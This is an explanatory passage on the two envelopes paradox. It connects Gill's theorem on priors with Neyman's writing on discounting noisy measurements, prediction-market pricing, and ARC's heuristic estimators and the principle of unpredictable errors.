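Gill thinks that blaming the paradox on infinity is another easy way to avoid the problem. Economists often assume there is a limit to how much any sum of money can be worth to you, which makes every expected value finite and prevents the paradox. But scientists in fields like finance and climatology use distributions with infinite expected values as reasonable approximations, and a prior that is finite in every respect can still cause much the same trouble.

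Gill's theorem concerns a sequence of proper priors that get closer to what the switching argument requires. With each successive prior, the chance that you hold the smaller amount gets closer to 1/2 for nearly all the amounts you are likely to find. Gill proves that the probability that X is less than any fixed positive percentage of its expected value, such as 1 per cent, then approaches 1.

When X is equally likely to be any of k powers of two, its expected value comes almost entirely from a few huge amounts that a player will rarely see. When k is 20, the expected value is about $52,429, but half the time X is less than 1 per cent of that. X is below 1 per cent of its expected value 87 per cent of the time when k is 100, and 98.4 per cent of the time when k is 1,000.

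Gill concludes that for someone with such a prior, steps 6 and 7 of the switching argument are very nearly correct, and the mistake is in step 8, which treats a higher expected value as a reason to swap. He thinks expected values shouldn't guide action when they are so far above almost every amount that could turn up. The example doesn't require a conclusion that strong, because for any finite k, the expected gain from swapping a sealed envelope correctly comes out as exactly zero if the calculation includes the largest amount.

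## Priors and expected value in Neyman's other writing

In the two envelopes problem, you use one number to estimate another, and the right estimate depends on what you believed before you saw the first. Neyman has studied similar problems elsewhere. His thesis on reasoning under constraints, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024), gives the example of someone who takes five tests for a disease and can't combine the results properly without knowing whether the tests tend to go wrong together.

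### How much to believe a measurement

In *How much do you believe your results?*, Neyman (2023) imagines a government programme that runs trials of 2,000 health interventions. The interventions' true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1. Each trial's result is the true quality plus random noise, which also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The trials are unbiased, so if you repeated one many times, the results would average out to the true quality.

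Suppose an intervention scores 4. Your best estimate of its quality is 2, because very few interventions have a quality as high as 4, and it is more likely that a fairly good one had a lucky trial. Quality and luck vary by the same amount, so on average each accounts for half of the score.

To find the right discount for other levels of noise, let Q be the quality and P the trial result, and look for the number β that makes βP the best estimate of Q. Neyman calculates the expected value of Q × P in two ways:

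- P is Q plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to Q, so E(QP) = E(Q²) = 1.
- The expected value of Q given P is βP, so E(QP) = βE(P²).

E(P²) is 1 plus the square of the noise's standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 1, β is 1/2. If it is 3, β is only 1/10, so an intervention with a very high score of 10 has an estimated quality of 1, which is better than about 84 per cent of interventions.

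If half the trials are precise and half are this noisy, the noisy trials produce the highest scores. But once you discount the scores, the ten interventions with the best estimates will almost certainly come from the precise trials.

Neyman doesn't mention envelopes in the post, but taking a trial result at face value is much the same mistake as the one in the switching argument. The noise averages zero for any given quality, but not for every result. Likewise, you have an even chance of holding the smaller amount for any given X, but not for every A.

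Just as a high score is evidence of a lucky trial, a large sum can be evidence that you hold the larger envelope. Suppose your prior for the smaller amount is a bell curve on a log scale, with a median of $16 and a standard deviation of one doubling. If you find $8, there is an 82 per cent chance that you hold the smaller amount, but if you find $64, the chance is only 18 per cent. Swapping raises your expected winnings if you find less than about $37.

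This depends on the prior, however. Under Broome's prior, the chance that you hold the larger amount is 3/5 whether you find $8 or $8,192. And if X can only be $1 or $4, finding $4 instead of $2 is a sign that you have the smaller amount.

Another difference is that Neyman's β gives the right estimate for every score with his bell curves, while the best fixed multiple for the envelopes is only a compromise. In the envelopes, A × B is always 2X², while A² is equally likely to be X² or 4X², an average of 2.5X². The multiple of A that estimates B with the smallest average squared error is therefore 2/2.5, or 0.8, under any prior that gives X² a finite expected value. This multiple is often wrong for the amount you find. In the four-amount game, it is too low unless you find $16, when it is too high.

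### When you don't know how noisy the measurement is

A reader of published trials often can't tell how noisy each one was. Neyman supposes that a trial is equally likely to have noise with a standard deviation of 1 or 3. A high score then makes the noisier kind more likely, so you should discount it more heavily. His formula gives these estimates:

| Trial result | Chance that the trial was precise | Expected quality |
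|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.62 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.60 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 1.00 |

A score of 4 is less impressive than a score of 2. The estimate eventually rises again because the noise can't be worse than 3, so a large enough score is still good even after you divide by ten.

Neyman then removes this limit by letting the noise's standard deviation follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The standard deviation is still between 1 and 3 in most trials, but it is far larger in a few. The expected quality now peaks at 0.57, at a score of about 2.8, and falls at higher scores because an enormous score is mostly evidence that the trial was very noisy.

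Such results depend on how often extreme values occur in the noise and in the quality itself. Fabien Roger, in a comment on the post, reports simulations with other distributions. You can trust the top results with little correction if extreme quality is more common than extreme noise, but not if extreme noise is more common. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results?* at the Effective Altruism Forum argues that extreme quality is more common in reality, since the best interventions are many times better than the average. Neyman replies that real studies are messy enough that you rarely know how large their errors are. The objection still limits how widely his most striking result applies, because that result assumes exceptional interventions are rare.

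In the two envelopes problem, unlike in the log-normal model, the "noise" can't exceed a factor of two. If you find a million dollars, the smaller amount is at least half a million, however unlikely you thought that was. You can still doubt that you hold the smaller envelope, but you can't dismiss the million as a bad measurement.

### Noisy and partial measurements

In a later review of his post, Neyman says that its lessons don't apply to partial measurements, which capture some effects perfectly and leave out others. Suppose a study measures an intervention's short-term benefits exactly but gives no information about its long-term effects, which you expect to average zero. Your best estimate of the total is then the benefit you measured, with no discount.

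Both kinds of measurement are unbiased, but in different senses. With a noisy measurement, the average result for a given quality equals that quality, while with a partial measurement, the average quality for a given result equals that result. Neyman points out that a measurement can be unbiased in both senses only if it is exactly right. A noisy measurement varies more than the true quality and a partial one varies less, so a measurement that was both would have to vary exactly as much as the true quality.

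Neyman thinks real measurements are usually noisy and partial, but mostly partial. A trial might show that a $5,000 donation for malaria prevention saves a child's life, but it wouldn't measure the suffering of the farm animals the child will later eat, or the child's influence on humanity's future. He tentatively concludes that the best speculative projects can still be better than well-tested ones, because their estimates are mainly partial rather than noisy.

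The same distinction applies to Ali and Baba in Nalebuff's version of the puzzle, where a coin decides whether Baba gets double or half of Ali's sum. Ali's sum resembles a partial measurement of Baba's because the coin toss is unrelated to what Ali has, so he can multiply his sum by 1.25 to get the expected value of Baba's without a prior. Baba's sum resembles a noisy measurement of Ali's because the coin has already affected it, so Baba needs a prior to estimate Ali's sum from it. In the standard puzzle, your position is more like Baba's.

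### The price of a bet on Christ's return

In March 2025, Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, offered a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. A "Yes" share paid $1 if he did, and a "No" share paid $1 if he didn't. Yes shares traded at about 3 cents, which people would usually read as a 3 per cent chance. In *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025), Neyman tries to explain who was buying Yes shares.

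Other traders had little reason to bet the price down. A trader would have had to lock up more than $1 million until the end of the year to win the $13,000 then available from Yes bettors. That was a return of about 1 per cent, less than safe government bonds paid.

Neyman considers three reasons to buy Yes and finds them unconvincing. Few people who believed in an imminent return would bet on it, Polymarket was unlikely to declare the wrong result, and several people had bet hundreds of dollars, which is a lot to spend on a joke. He prefers a theory from his friend Jesse Richardson, a Polymarket trader, that the buyers expected to sell their shares at a higher price before the year ended.

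Neyman gives an example in the comments on *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*. You buy Yes for 3 cents, and someone else buys No for 97. In November, the other trader needs cash for a better bet on the New York mayoral election, so they sell their No share for 95 cents. At that price, your Yes share is worth 5 cents, and you make 2 cents even though nobody has changed their mind about Christ's return.

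The value of a Yes share therefore depends on both the chance that it pays out and the price you might sell it for. If you were certain that Christ wouldn't return, but thought you had a 60 per cent chance of selling the share for 5 cents, it would be worth 3 cents to you. Neyman notes that even a market certain to resolve to No could trade above zero.

His best evidence comes from the 2024 US presidential election. In late October, shares in Kamala Harris winning Kentucky cost about 0.3 cents, and Neyman put her real chance at 0.1 per cent. On election day the price reached about 1.5 cents as traders sold their No shares to raise cash for other bets. Anyone who had bought in October could sell for five times what they had paid.

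Resale probably doesn't fully explain the 3 per cent price. Neyman later learned that a leading trader who knew the largest Yes holders thought his theory was partly right. The trader said that Polymarket's rewards for people who offer to trade also played a role. Other commenters thought Neyman underestimated the risk that Polymarket would settle the market incorrectly, since it had done so with other markets.

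Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that people bet about $3.3 million on the question during 2025. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* says a similar market in 2026 was distorted for another reason. Traders could also bet on whether its odds would rise above 5 per cent, and some pushed the price up to win that bet.

Unlike the two envelopes, Yes and No shares are not interchangeable. A trader who sells No at a loss can still be better off, because cash is more useful to them now than at the end of the year, an advantage that swapping envelopes doesn't offer.

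If traders in October had known Kentucky shares would rise to 1.5 cents, they would have bought them until the price was close to 1.5 cents. If everyone can predict a rise, the current price is too low. Neyman and his colleagues apply a similar idea to estimates of mathematical quantities.

### Estimators that can't predict their own errors

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), which Neyman co-wrote, discusses a hypothetical algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that estimates a quantity from whatever arguments it receives about it. Like a proof checker, it only assesses arguments and doesn't come up with its own. But the arguments only have to improve the estimate, not prove anything.

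Their main example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Without calculating any roots, you would estimate each digit as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, and the total as 90. If you then learn that the first digit is 5, your estimate should rise to 90.5. The second digit is 4, which brings it back to 90. Once you know all twenty digits, you have the true total, 78.

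After learning the first digit, you know that the second will change your estimate to something between 86 and 95. But these ten possible estimates average 90.5, so you can't predict whether yours will go up or down. If you could, you should have changed it already. Christiano and colleagues call this the principle of unpredictable errors. Their simplest version of it, iterated estimation, says that

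G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Here G is the estimator, Y is the quantity, Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a subset of Π. When the estimator has only the arguments in Π′, the expected value of its estimate after it receives the rest of Π should equal its current estimate. They modelled this on the law of iterated expectations, with arguments in place of observed facts.

A second property, error orthogonality, requires that an estimator's errors be uncorrelated with any estimate it makes from the same arguments or fewer. Taking trial results at face value fails a similar test, because when the score is 4, the estimate is expected to be 2 too high.

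The principle is hard to turn into a useful test. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising questions about its own future estimates and repeating its current answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried requiring the estimator's errors to average zero over a specified range of problems. For one simple type of problem, they proved that the standard way of combining estimates to achieve this would take an impractical amount of computation. For another, the method could give a negative estimate for a quantity that had to be positive. They rejected this approach, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it hasn't found a satisfactory formal version of the principle.

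ARC's practical aim is to estimate how often a neural network will do something catastrophic, which may happen too rarely to show up in random tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the more concrete goal of analysing a network's structure to estimate its average output at least as well as random testing could in the same time. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that does better than random testing for one simple kind of untrained network.

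### Is a predictable gain a predictable error?

The switching argument estimates B as 1.25A, and you can predict the average error in this estimate before opening either envelope. A and B have the same expected value, so if it is finite, the estimate is too high by a quarter of that value on average. In the four-amount game, where each envelope is worth $5.625 on average, the average error is about $1.41.

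Estimating that B equals A gives an average error of zero, but you can still predict the error from the amount you find. In the same game, this estimate is $8 too high if you find $16. The correct conditional expected values also have an average error of zero, and you can't predict their error from the amount you find.

A predictable gain isn't always an error, though. Ali can correctly predict that he would gain by swapping with Baba. The principle of unpredictable errors is about two estimates of the same quantity, one made with more information than the other, and it doesn't require two envelopes to be equally valuable. In the standard puzzle, a predictable gain is suspicious because the symmetry between the envelopes makes the expected gain zero before you look.

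The comparison also fails when the expected values are infinite. Under Broome's prior, you will want to swap whatever amount you find, but this doesn't contradict any earlier estimate, because the expected gain from swapping a sealed envelope is undefined. This can't happen with the square roots, because twenty digits add up to at most 180.
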